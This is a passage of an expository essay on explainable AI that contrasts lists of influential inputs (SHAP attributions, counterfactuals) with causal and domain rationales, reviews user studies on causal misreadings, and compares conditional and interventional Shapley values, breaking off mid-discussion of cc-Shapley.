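# Causal and domain rationales in explanations of influential model inputs

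## What is missing when an explanation only names the influential inputs?

A predictive model is a program that turns facts about a case into an output, usually a number. For example, it might turn a patient's test results into a risk of death, or a borrower's finances into a chance of repayment. In machine learning, a program fits the model's rule to past cases, and that rule may combine hundreds of inputs in ways its developers cannot follow. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to make such outputs understandable to people. One standard kind of explanation is a list of influential inputs, which are the features, words or image regions whose values noticeably changed the output.

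A list of influential inputs can be accurate and still not tell the reader why those inputs matter. A borrower who learns that her savings counted against her may well ask what savings have to do with the decision. The book chapter *Interpretability* defines interpretability both as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision and as the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. A person can do the second without the first, since someone with the bank's formula and a calculator can predict every decision without knowing why the formula includes savings.

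### One refusal, two explanations

A hypothetical bank uses a model that takes two inputs, income and savings, and predicts the percentage chance that an applicant will repay. The bank lends if the prediction is 80 or above. The average prediction for past applicants is 85. An applicant with an income of £24,000 and savings of £300 gets 65, so the bank turns her down.

An attribution is a score for how much one input contributed to one output. Her attributions are −7 for income and −13 for savings. They add up to −20, which is her predicted score of 65 minus the average prediction of 85. They do not break down the 65 itself or the 15 points by which she missed the cut-off.

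These particular scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they share out a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their widely used method, SHAP, on them. The formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the score of input $i$, $F$ is the set of all inputs, and $S$ is any group of inputs that excludes $i$. The term $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the values of the inputs in $S$ are known, and it depends on how the absent inputs are filled in. The square bracket is the change in expected output from learning $i$ once $S$ is known. The fraction weights that change by the share of all possible orders of revealing the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The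 sum is therefore the average change from learning $i$ across all orders.

Two inputs can be revealed in only two orders. Before either is known, the model's expected output is 85. If her income is revealed first, the expectation drops to 79, and her savings then lower it to 65, so income gets −6 and savings −14. If her savings are revealed first, it drops to 73 and then to 65, so savings get −12 and income −8. Averaging the two orders gives −7 for income and −13 for savings. The order matters because this model's penalty for both shortfalls together is larger than the sum of the separate penalties. In a linear model with independent inputs, as Lundberg and Lee note, an input's score is just its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. An applicant with exactly average savings would then score zero for savings, however heavily the model weights them.

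The case for Shapley values rests on a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up one score per input, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores and the base value add up to the output, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes an older shortcut for decision trees, Saabas values, which add up correctly but lack the third property because they don't average over all orders of adding the inputs. These properties concern only how credit is divided fairly among the inputs, so the scores would stay the same if "savings" were renamed "shoe size" throughout.

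A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how an input would have to differ for the output to change. If her savings had been £1,200, the model would have returned 80 and she would have got the loan. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, a law review article, describe a version by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell that uses the smallest change to the world that gives a different answer. An income of £38,000 would also have got her to 80, so finding the smallest change means comparing £14,000 more a year with £900 more in the bank, and it is not obvious how to do that. Selbst and Barocas mention other criteria, such as choosing the inputs the person controls most, or those that would cost her least to change.

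Examples with only two inputs make both methods look better than they are. American law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and in 1980 the legal scholar Winnie Taylor imagined a points system with eight factors and an applicant who falls one point short. Every factor is then a principal reason for the refusal, since a better value on any of them would have led to approval. Selbst and Barocas see the same problem in modern attribution when many inputs each contribute a little, because the full list is as hard to understand as the model and a short list is arbitrary.

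Even a short list of influential inputs leaves out why they matter. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) reviewed existing techniques and picked out twelve forms of explanation that people without technical training can follow. These include attributions, counterfactual examples, decision rules, similar past cases and figures on the model's performance. None of the twelve explains why an input bears on the outcome. Yet Jin and colleagues also cite Tim Miller's survey of the social sciences, which found that people prefer explanations that give causes.

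### Why savings?

The applicant's question has at least three kinds of answer, and they are easy to mistake for one another.

An engineer might give the computational path, the steps inside the model that lead from the input to the output. For example, the model might subtract points when savings are below £1,200, and a few more if income is also low. This is a claim about the model, and you can check it by inspecting the model's internals or running it on altered inputs.

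An economist might give a causal rationale, which states the process in the world that connects savings with repayment. Savings might cover a car repair, so the borrower can still make that month's payment. Or savings might have no effect on repayment, and steady work might be a common cause that makes people more likely both to save and to repay. A causal graph shows such claims, with variables as points and arrows from causes to effects. The first explanation has an arrow from savings to repayment. The second has arrows from work to savings and from work to repayment, but no arrow between savings and repayment.

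Under either graph, savers in the bank's records would repay more often, so that pattern alone cannot show which graph is right. An intervention could, because it sets a variable from outside, written do(savings = £1,200), rather than just observing its value. Suppose a relative gives the applicant £900. Her chance of repaying rises if the car-repair story is right and stays the same if the steady-work story is the whole truth, but the model returns 80 in both cases. The counterfactual explanation showed her how to change the model's output, but not whether her risk would change too. Selbst and Barocas make a related point about "gaming" a scoring system. The changes people make to improve their scores sometimes also change the likelihood of the outcome, in which case "gaming" is hardly the right word.

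A credit officer might give a domain rationale, a reason based on the terms and knowledge of the field. She might explain that underwriters want three monthly instalments in reserve, which is £1,200 on a loan with £400 instalments. Such a reason may rest on a causal process or equally on a rule or convention of the trade.

Any one of these can be true while the others are false. Suppose the model does apply the £1,200 line, but steady work explains the whole pattern, and underwriters of small loans never look at savings. Then the engineer is right, and the stories about car repairs and reserves are both wrong. Or suppose savings do help people keep paying through bad months, but there is no custom about reserves, and the model checks whether savings reach 5% of yearly income. On her income of £24,000 that is also £1,200, so she would get the same counterfactual explanation. The bank could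 then write her a letter that is right about household finance but wrong about what the model computed. Or suppose the custom is real, but the model uses the 5% test and savings have no effect on repayment. The officer could then sincerely give her trade's standard reason, and it would describe neither the model nor the cause of missed payments.

### A visible rule that makes no sense

Selbst and Barocas argue that a simpler model would not settle all this, because critics of algorithms tend to conflate two complaints. A model is inscrutable when its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can work through them in their head. It is nonintuitive when people can see the rule but cannot make sense of why it should hold. They chose "nonintuitive" over "counterintuitive" because a counterintuitive result is the opposite of what people expect, whereas here people have no expectation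 to begin with. They borrow an example from Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast.

Taylor described a real credit scoring system that gave 39 points to applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months. Those with between six months and a year and five months got 30, and those with between a year and a half and three years and five months got 27. Applicants had to stay at least seven and a half years to get 39 points again. Selbst and Barocas cite the scheme as an example of complexity, since a simple summary leaves things out and a complete one would overwhelm the applicant. It seems at least as good an example of how naming the influential inputs can leave out the reasons they matter. The address scores are easy to list, but they don't explain why five months at an address should score higher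 than two years.

Zerilli writes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research in explainable AI treats explanation as a way for interested parties to assess whether a decision is justified. For that purpose, a description of the rule gives people only part of what they need. Selbst and Barocas think that people supply the rest by intuition, usually without noticing.

Sometimes intuition correctly explains why an input matters. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model for predicting complications from pneumonia had associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern was present in the records because patients with asthma monitored their breathing, came to hospital earlier, and got quicker and more focused treatment. An attribution would have correctly shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but people needed medical knowledge to see that the treatment produced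 the pattern. If a hospital had used the prediction to give asthma patients less urgent care, it would have removed the cause of their good results.

But the asthma case is unusually easy to explain intuitively. Selbst and Barocas imagine that the records had instead tied the outcome to skin cancer. No clinician would have a ready explanation for that pattern, but it would still be wrong to dismiss it as an accident of the data. People can also accept an explanation too easily. In another well-known case, researchers applied LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple linear formula to a model's behaviour around one prediction, to a model for telling wolves from huskies. They found that the model relied mostly on snow in the background. This seems plausible because wolves live where it snows. But while writing their article, Selbst and Barocas found that they disagreed about which animal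 had been the one in the snow, and they concluded that they would have found the explanation equally convincing with the animals reversed.

James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagine a hiring model that relies on musical taste, which correlates with both job performance and membership of a legally protected group. If nobody can explain why taste correlates with performance, they would presume that the model is using taste as a proxy for group membership, and require the employer to show otherwise. Selbst and Barocas reply that some unknown but legitimate trait might explain both taste and performance. They add that requiring causal explanations would not guarantee rules that make sense to people, because the real causes of human behaviour can be as strange as any correlation. They propose instead that developers document how they built the model and why they made their choices.

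The objection is right that being unable to think of a rationale for an input is weak evidence against it. But the remedy answers a different question from the applicant's. Documents can show that the bank chose savings carefully without showing whether savings affect repayment.

### The missing warrant

An explanation that only names the influential inputs is missing what the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called a warrant. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), he distinguished the parts of an argument by the questions a challenger might ask. Suppose someone claims that Harry is a British subject. Asked for evidence, the arguer offers data, in this case that Harry was born in Bermuda. Asked how the data support the claim, the arguer offers a warrant, which is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, stresses that a warrant is a general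 rule rather than another premise. It licenses the step from facts of one sort to a conclusion of another, for Harry and for everyone else born in Bermuda. If someone doubts the rule itself, the arguer needs backing for it, here the British Nationality Acts.

The loan refusal has a claim (this applicant is too likely to fall behind) and data (savings of £300). An attribution adds a number for how far the data moved the output, but no warrant. One could easily supply the warrant that applicants with so little saved generally fall behind more often, and the bank's records would back it. This is a proper warrant in Toulmin's sense even though it contains nothing about causes, so a warrant requires less than a causal rationale does. The applicant would probably still ask why people with so little saved fall behind more often.

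This gap predates machine learning. Expert systems, which apply rules that engineers collect from human specialists, could answer "why?" by printing the chain of rules they had used. Yetim (2008), in *A Framework for Organizing Justifications for Strategic Use in Adaptive Interaction Contexts*, points out that such a trace lacks the background knowledge that led the specialist to the rules. His example, taken from Ye and Johnson (1995), resembles the loan case. A firm shows a cash overdraft, so it probably has liquidity problems. The warrant is that the firm has no money in hand to repay its debts as they come due, and the backing is that accounting principles treat its other assets as less liquid than cash. A user could read the whole trace and still not learn this domain rationale.

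Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from Intelligent Systems*, reviewed the research on explanations of this kind and drew on Toulmin to argue that those with adequate justification should be more persuasive and lead to greater trust and acceptance. This is a prediction about readers, and a warrant that persuades them may have little to do with what the program did. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it is convincing and faithful if it accurately describes what the model did. Yetim openly aims for plausibility. He wants to choose whichever justification best persuades customers to buy, and his examples recommend the same hypertext software with one warrant about accessibility and another about efficient reading.

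Hitchcock's account allows one step to have several warrants. When nobody can ask the arguer, he writes, there is usually no single right answer to how the argument gets from its data to its claim, so it is sensible to check whether any candidate warrant is well established. But a model got from £300 to 65 in a particular way, and a well-established warrant may not match it. An applicant who reads "savings: −13" could attribute it to the broken-down car, a lack of thrift or a bank rule about reserves, and the number is equally consistent with all three.

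## What connections do people infer when none is stated?

When an explanation names the influential inputs without giving reasons, readers often supply their own. Some mistake a fact about the model for a fact about the world, as the loan applicant would if she took the −13 for her savings as proof that saving more makes people repay. Others draw conclusions about the model that the explanation doesn't support. For example, they assume that savings is the most influential input because a counterfactual mentions it.

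### An office plant and a pay rise

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people in the UK and Ireland to advise a friend called Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The control group of 30 were told only that various factors are related to pay. Another 31 were told that an AI system had used those factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000 a year, a cut-off close to the British median. The other 32 were told this and also given a counterfactual explanation for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

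Tešić and Hahn devised the nine factors to relate to pay in different ways. An advanced degree or a job in a particular sector could plausibly raise someone's salary, while an office plant or a smart watch presumably has no effect on it. Expensive clothes, expensive haircuts and a penthouse flat are more likely to be results of high pay than causes of it. The other two factors were hours of sleep and frequent skiing trips.

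For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect employees with it to earn more, how confident they were in that answer, and whether they would recommend it to Tom in the hope of raising his salary. The recommendation rating measured causal belief, because someone can expect penthouse tenants to be well paid without thinking that renting a penthouse would get Tom a rise.

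People who saw the explanations were more willing to recommend acting on the factors than people who saw only the prediction or people in the control group (p < .001 for both comparisons, where p is the chance of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect). The prediction alone made no detectable difference to recommendations (p = .74). Both groups who heard about the AI system rated the factors as better predictors of pay than the control group did, but the explanations had no detectable further effect on these ratings (p = .36). It is therefore hard to argue that participants recommended the plant because they now thought plant owners were better paid.

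The change came from the seven less promising factors, across which the groups clearly differed. Recommendations for a degree and for a change of sector did not differ significantly, perhaps because they were already high and the scale stopped at 100.

The effect was small. The group a person was in accounted for about 3% of the variation in the ratings (η² = .03), and Tešić and Hahn describe the experiment as underpowered. They tested only one domain, which most people know something about. They expect at least as large an effect in unfamiliar domains, because the factors for which explanations consistently raised recommendations were those people thought weakly related to salary. That is a reasonable guess, but they have not tested it.

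The control group answered the same question about the same plant and was less willing to recommend it, so the plant's low price and harmlessness to Tom don't explain the difference between the groups. Recommendations could still be a poor measure of causal belief if some participants took the explanations as a hint about the answers the researchers wanted, which is harder to rule out.

A second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the first and added a warning for half of them. Among those who got no warning, the explanations again strengthened recommendations but did not detectably raise expectations. People who saw only the prediction also gave stronger recommendations than the control group this time. The counterfactuals increased the causal reading, but some people may infer a cause just from hearing that an AI system uses a factor.

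### Why "if" suggests a cause

People regularly use counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened otherwise, to talk about and judge causes, so the result fits what psychologists already knew. Tešić and Hahn cite an experiment by Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne about a runner who sprains her ankle, takes a painkiller that causes fatigue, and loses her race. People judge that the painkiller caused the loss if they know she could have taken another without side effects, but they blame it less if the alternative would have tired her too.

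A counterfactual explanation answers a "what if" question about a program's output. For example, if Tom had owned a plant, the system would have predicted a higher salary. A reader who misses the word "predicted" is left with the claim that owning a plant raises people's pay.

An explanation could also state the causal claim openly with the word "because". In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) compared this wording with a counterfactual one. Their 127 participants used a simulated app that calculated whether drinkers were over the legal alcohol limit for driving by applying a standard formula to five inputs: units drunk, body weight, length of the drinking session, gender, and whether the person had a full stomach. Participants first judged 40 cases, and after each one they saw the app's answer with a line of text. One group read that John would have been under the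 limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. Another read that John was over the limit because he drank four units. The control group read only that John was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback.

Over both rounds, the counterfactual group agreed with the app in 63.6% of cases, the "because" group in 61.4% and the control group in 59.0%. Half of the drinkers were over the limit, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Only the gap between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant. With practice, people got better at cases that depended on gender or a full stomach, which have two values each. They did not improve on units, weight or duration, where they would have had to learn a threshold.

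The groups differed more in how they felt about the app. On a satisfaction questionnaire the counterfactual group averaged 27.8 and the "because" group 22.8, and on a trust questionnaire they averaged 26.2 and 20.2. The control group, which had no explanations, fell in between on both. Warren and colleagues suggest that the "because" sentences disappointed people by telling them nothing new, since they could already see that John had drunk four units. To give a causal rationale, a sentence would need more than the word "because"; it would have to explain how alcohol builds up in the blood and why four units are too many for someone of John's weight.

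Tešić and Hahn cite this experiment as evidence that counterfactuals encourage causal readings, but it offers only weak support. Warren and colleagues measured how well people predicted the app's answers and how much they liked and trusted it, but not what they believed about alcohol. A mistaken causal reading would also have been hard to detect in this domain, because drinking more does raise blood alcohol, so participants who confused the model with the world would still have formed a true belief.

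### Attributions as advice

People also read causes into plain attributions. Jin and colleagues interviewed 32 people in the Vancouver area and showed them cards with mock-ups of different explanations. The participants imagined using AI to price a house, check their risk of diabetes, choose a self-driving car or study birds for an exam. All of them understood the attributions intuitively, but some assumed that the scores described causes, usually when they were looking for a way to improve the predicted outcome.

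One participant saw that body weight scored higher than exercise in the diabetes prediction and planned to change their diet rather than go to the gym every day. Another treated the scores as a list of targets and would have started with the highest. A third would have focused on blood sugar and paid less attention to calories if calories scored lower, as if the two were unrelated.

A causal graph helps show the problem with the gym decision. Exercise can reduce body weight, so the graph needs an arrow from exercise to weight and another from weight to diabetes. Adding exercise to a model that already includes weight may improve its predictions only a little, so exercise could get a low score and still be a good way to reduce the risk of diabetes.

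Participants also invented procedures for the model. When they saw similar past cases, which contain nothing about how the model reached its output, they compared the cases and made up a decision process for it. Some who saw a card of decision rules thought people had written the rules as instructions to the AI. These guesses are about how the model computes its output rather than about diabetes or birds.

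Jin and colleagues refer to "some participants" without giving a number, and the scores on the cards were placeholders rather than output from a real model. The interviews are good evidence that people make these mistakes, but they don't show how often.

### Gaps that readers do not notice

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues counted the mistakes people made about a model in an online experiment. The 200 participants were in the UK, and most knew little or nothing about machine learning. The researchers used diabetes data to train a small decision tree and a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Because both models are transparent, the researchers could make sure that every explanation was faithful to the model, so inaccurate explanations could not have caused the mistakes.

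Each participant saw four explanations, each for a different patient and a differently named disease. After each explanation, they judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer from it. The explanation contained enough information to settle only one of the statements.

| Explanation | What it gives | What it leaves open | Correct answers about what it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
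| Feature importance, as a bar chart | How much the model relies on each input overall | Whether a higher value raises or lowers the predicted risk | 68% |
| Decision surface, a map of the output as two inputs vary | How one patient's prediction changes with those two inputs | Whether those two inputs matter most | 85% |
| Counterfactual | A change in the inputs that would alter one patient's prediction | Whether those inputs matter most | 53% |
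| The model itself | The full formula or tree | The combined effect of several inputs | 50% |

Participants did much worse on the statements that the explanations left open. Of these, they did best on counterfactuals, where 39% correctly chose "cannot infer". Choosing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements each person judged, but on average people chose it less than twice.

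People were also overconfident. For both feature importance and the model itself, those who wrongly thought they could infer an answer were more confident than those who realised they could not. When an explanation did contain the answer, people who got it right were more confident than those who got it wrong.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also easier to over-interpret. Their evidence is mixed. People recognised the limits of counterfactuals more often than those of the two easier explanations. But the full model was about as hard to understand as the counterfactuals, and people were not significantly better at recognising its limits than those of the easier explanations. Participants who understood more of what the explanations gave were also not significantly better or worse at noticing what the explanations left out.

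The wording of the statements suggests that some mistakes came from what participants already knew about diabetes. After seeing a feature importance chart for diabetes, participants judged whether the model would predict a higher risk for someone whose body mass index and insulin went up. The chart had no plus or minus signs, so participants could not tell from it whether these increases would raise or lower the predicted risk. But someone who had heard that diabetes is more common among overweight people would have a reason to answer "true", and might be right about the model. Such a participant may have read the chart correctly and then lost track of which part of the answer came from the chart and which from memory.

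This would fit what the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil call the illusion of explanatory depth, which Xuan and colleagues describe as people feeling that they understand a topic far more deeply than they do. Warren and colleagues mention the same illusion and worry that explanations could make people feel better about a system without giving them insight into it. A reader who feels sure of how excess weight leads to diabetes is unlikely to notice that the explanation didn't say how.

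### When the inputs match what the reader believes

If readers supply the missing connection from their own beliefs, a list of inputs should be more convincing when it matches those beliefs. In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) tested this with a field experiment at six job centres in a European country between October 2019 and June 2020. Counsellors there rate each newly registered person's risk of being out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. In the experiment, a model with 95 inputs made the first assessment, which the counsellor could keep or overrule. At three of the centres, counsellors also saw the six inputs that SHAP ranked as most influential. All counsellors then rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5.

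Wan and colleagues used a statistical model to find the seven inputs that best accounted for the counsellors' final assessments, rather than asking the counsellors what they thought caused long-term unemployment. These inputs included age, previous long-term unemployment and a social integration subsidy. The researchers then compared cases where at least four of the six SHAP inputs were among these seven with cases where none were.

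They found that showing the inputs increased confidence in the matching cases by 0.28 points relative to the others. The averages implied by their regression are more informative than this one number:

| | No inputs match | Four or more match |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellors who did not see the SHAP inputs | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| Counsellors who saw them | 3.63 | 3.77 |

Most of the 0.28 comes from the left-hand column. Counsellors who saw six inputs that played little part in their own judgements were less confident than those who saw none. Those who saw a list that matched their own judgements were only slightly more confident than those who saw none. This breakdown assumes that counsellors at the two sets of centres were about equally confident to begin with. If they were, unfamiliar reasons lowered counsellors' confidence much more than familiar ones raised it.

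The difference shrank as Wan and colleagues made the comparison less extreme. It was 0.08 points when they compared the matching cases with those where at most one input matched, and 0.03 when they allowed up to two. They argue that this gradient makes an unrelated difference between the centres an unlikely explanation. But there were only six centres. The counsellors had also seen the model's assessment before giving their own, so the seven inputs may partly reflect the model rather than the counsellors' prior beliefs.

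Wan and colleagues think that counsellors interpret the SHAP inputs as causes. On their account, a counsellor who sees "over 56" on the list takes it to mean that being over 56 makes people stay unemployed, when it only describes what moved the model's output. If she already believed that, she feels her belief has been confirmed. The results are consistent with this account, but they would look the same if counsellors thought of age merely as a good predictor.

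Either way, if two people had the same predicted risk, a counsellor might give scarce help to the one whose list made more sense to her. The experiment measured confidence, not who got help or whose assessment proved correct, so it is still unclear how often this happens.

### Warning people about correlation

The simplest remedy is to tell readers not to draw the causal conclusion. In their second experiment, Tešić and Hahn gave half of the participants in each group a note about correlation and causation. For people who saw the counterfactual explanations, the note said that AI systems learn correlations in data, that a factor can be correlated with a higher salary without causing it, and that the explanations were also about correlations. Participants saw the note on its own page and again before the questions.

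Among people who saw the explanations, those who also read the note gave weaker recommendations than those who did not (p = .01). Their ratings were about the same as those of people who saw the prediction without any explanation. The note did not significantly change their expectations, which is desirable because a factor that predicts salary still does so after the warning.

But the note did not bring their recommendations down to the control group's level, and it did not significantly change the recommendations of people who had seen only the prediction. It seems to have removed roughly the effect that the counterfactuals had added, but not the effect of whatever people inferred from hearing that an AI system used these factors. The participants had also read the note more than once just before they gave their ratings. A borrower who finds one such sentence at the bottom of a bank's letter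 might pay it less attention.

Jin and colleagues advise designers to warn users that changing an important input may not change the outcome in the real world. Wan and colleagues recommend explicitly discouraging decision-makers from treating explanations as descriptions of causes, and training them in how the algorithm works and where it falls short. They also suggest showing people many past cases and their outcomes, so that they bring better beliefs to an explanation. This goes further than a warning because it gives people something to replace the mistaken inference with.

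Another weakness of a general warning is that it applies equally to every input. Tešić and Hahn's note appeared to lower recommendations for almost all of the factors, although an advanced degree probably raises someone's pay more than an office plant does. The note made people more cautious without helping them distinguish between such factors.

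## Does an input's score describe the model or the world?

Readers have some excuse for treating an attribution as a fact about the world, because one of the two ways researchers compute Shapley values mixes facts about the model with facts about the people in the data. Both ways use the same formula, in which the inputs become known one at a time. A model can't return an output while some of its inputs are missing, so whoever computes the score has to decide what values to fill in.

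### Filling in the missing inputs

Suppose you know that an applicant has a high income but don't yet know her savings. You could average the model's output over past applicants who also had high incomes. Statisticians call this conditioning on what you observed:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Or you could keep her income fixed and fill in savings from past applicants picked at random, whatever they earned. This is an intervention on the model's inputs:

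$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

In both formulas, $f$ is the model and $X$ is the inputs of a random past applicant. The values $x_S$ are the revealed inputs $S$ of the applicant being explained, and $X_{\bar S}$ are the random applicant's values for the remaining inputs. The two rules give the same scores when the inputs are independent, but income and savings are rarely independent.

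Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an extreme example, adapted here to a loan. Income and savings are each 0 (low) or 1 (high) with equal chance, and they are always equal. The model outputs savings and doesn't use income. The applicant has 1 for both, so her output is 1. The average output is 1/2, so the scores for income and savings must add up to the difference, 1/2.

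If you condition and reveal her income first, you learn that her savings must also be 1, so the expected output rises from 1/2 to 1. Revealing her savings then adds nothing. If you intervene and reveal her income first, the savings you fill in are still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the expected output stays at 1/2 until you reveal her savings.

| Order | Conditioning: income | Conditioning: savings | Intervening: income | Intervening: savings |
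|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Savings first | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

Conditioning gives half the credit to an input that the model doesn't use. If the bank replaces the model with one that outputs income and doesn't use savings, every applicant gets the same prediction as before. Conditioning again gives 1/4 to each input, but intervening gives 1/2 to income and 0 to savings. If two models agree on all real applicants, you can't tell from conditioning scores which one the bank is running.

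### The case for intervening

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP scores using conditional expectations. Because these are hard to compute, they approximated them by treating the inputs as independent, which amounts to intervening. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. They wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with more accurate conditional expectations.

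They distinguish an applicant's real savings from the number the bank enters into its program. The two are normally equal, but a clerk could type a different number without changing anybody's account. The numbers in the program cause its output, regardless of what causes what outside the computer, so you find the effect of one number by changing it and leaving the others alone. Conditioning on a high income also changes what you expect the applicant's savings to be, so it attributes part of the effect of savings to income.

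Janzing and colleagues also compared the two rules on linear models, using simulated data and measurements from smartphone motion sensors. They took an input's true contribution to be its weight times the difference between its value and its average, and intervening came closer to this than conditioning did. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear model that product is exactly the Shapley value that intervening gives, so the comparison assumed that intervening was correct. The argument about changing one number at a time is more convincing than these tests.

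The main objection is that intervening can create combinations of inputs that never occur. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) credits this objection to Christopher Frye and colleagues, among others. In the loan example, filling in savings at random creates people with a high income and low savings, although no such applicant exists. This did no harm there because the model didn't use income. But suppose the model output 5 whenever income was 1 and savings were 0, and otherwise output savings as before. No real applicant would trigger this quirk, yet intervening would give our applicant 1.25 for income and −0.75 for savings, so her savings would seem to count against her. One could defend these scores on the grounds that the quirk is part of the program, but it won't affect any decision the bank makes.

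### The case for conditioning

Chen and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on whether you want scores that are "true to the model" or "true to the data", and they illustrate each aim with an experiment.

For the first, Chen and colleagues trained a model on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's inputs by score and, starting at the top, replaced up to ten of them with their average values. The predicted odds of default fell much further when they ranked the inputs by intervening. This makes sense, since changing an input the model doesn't use can't change its output. Intervening is therefore the better rule for an applicant who wants to know which changes would lower her predicted risk. They measured only the model's prediction, so their result doesn't show that these changes would make anyone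 more likely to repay.

For the second, they imagined biologists looking for the genes that determine whether a cancer drug works. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated each patient's response to a drug by adding up the measurements of 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise, so they knew which genes should score highly. They then fitted a lasso, a type of linear model that tends to keep a few inputs from each correlated group and drop the others. If the lasso drops a gene that matters and keeps a correlated one, intervening gives the dropped gene a score of zero, while conditioning still gives it some credit. Ranking the genes by conditioning identified more of the 40.

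But conditioning also gives credit to genes that are only correlated with those 40, so the ranking is a shortlist for laboratory tests rather than a list of causes. Chen and colleagues found that intervening worked about as well as conditioning when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated inputs. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas the calculations for conditioning took six hours.

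Conditioning can also draw attention to characteristics that a model doesn't use directly. Chen and colleagues used health survey data on 25,535 people to predict death within five years. Their model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). Intervening gave BMI a score of zero, but conditioning gave it a nonzero score because it correlates with inputs the model did use. Conditioning could also show that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic its developers had excluded, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis could do this too.

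Scores computed by intervening measure how much each input moved the model's output, while scores computed by conditioning measure how much knowing each fact about a person would help you guess that output. A borrower who reads "savings: −13" needs to know which method the bank used, because under conditioning, savings could score −13 even if the model never used it.

### A breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

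Neither rule gives a causal rationale. The word "intervening" is misleading because do(savings = 1) changes a number in the program, not the applicant's actual savings. The scores would be the same whether savings help people repay or steady work fully explains why people with savings repay more often. Conditioning does use information about the world outside the program, but only about which facts tend to occur together.

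Basu (2020), in *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability*, adds that an input can be important for a model's output and irrelevant to the outcome that the model predicts. A score can also suggest an effect in the world that doesn't exist, as Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show with a simple medical example. A patient takes a blood glucose test for diabetes but ignores the instruction to skip breakfast. Her glucose reading is

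$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

Here $C$ is the carbohydrate in her breakfast, which averages 60. $Y$ is 1 if she has diabetes, which 15% of patients do, and 0 otherwise. $U$ is random noise. In this example, what people eat for breakfast is unrelated to whether they have diabetes, so the causal graph has arrows from breakfast and diabetes to glucose, but none between breakfast and diabetes.

A variable that two arrows point to, like glucose here, is a collider. Two unrelated causes of a collider become correlated once you know its value. Suppose the glucose reading is 130. Diabetes is the likely explanation if the patient ate very little, but if she ate a lot, breakfast alone explains the reading. With Martin and Haufe's numbers, the probability of diabetes is 99% if her carbohydrate intake was 20, 21% if it was 60, and 0.04% if it was 100.

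We can calculate Shapley values by conditioning for the patient with a reading of 130 and an intake of 100. If you learn about her breakfast first, the probability of diabetes stays at 15%. If you learn her glucose first, it rises to about 18%, and learning about her breakfast then lowers it by 18 percentage points to almost zero. Averaging 0 and −18 gives breakfast a score of −9. Glucose gets −6, because it adds 3 points when it comes first and subtracts 15 when it comes second.

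The big breakfast gets a score of −9 because knowing about it helps a doctor interpret the glucose reading. Statisticians call a variable like this a suppressor, because it improves predictions by removing noise from another variable. Someone who took the −9 as a causal claim would wrongly conclude that a big breakfast protects people from diabetes.

Martin and Haufe calculate scores for the outcome itself rather than for the output of a particular model. But intervening on a model's inputs wouldn't solve the problem. A good diagnostic model that used both numbers would lower its prediction for a bigger breakfast at the same glucose level, so breakfast would still get a negative score. That score would describe the model accurately but mislead anyone who took it as a fact about breakfast.

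### Removing the false association

Martin and Haufe's correction, cc-Shapley, needs a causal graph of the real variables. The "cc" stands for "causal context", where the context is the set of variables already revealed. Ordinary Shapley values treat the context as something you observe. Martin and Haufe instead imagine setting it from outside, and measure how much the variable $X_j$ then changes the expected outcome:

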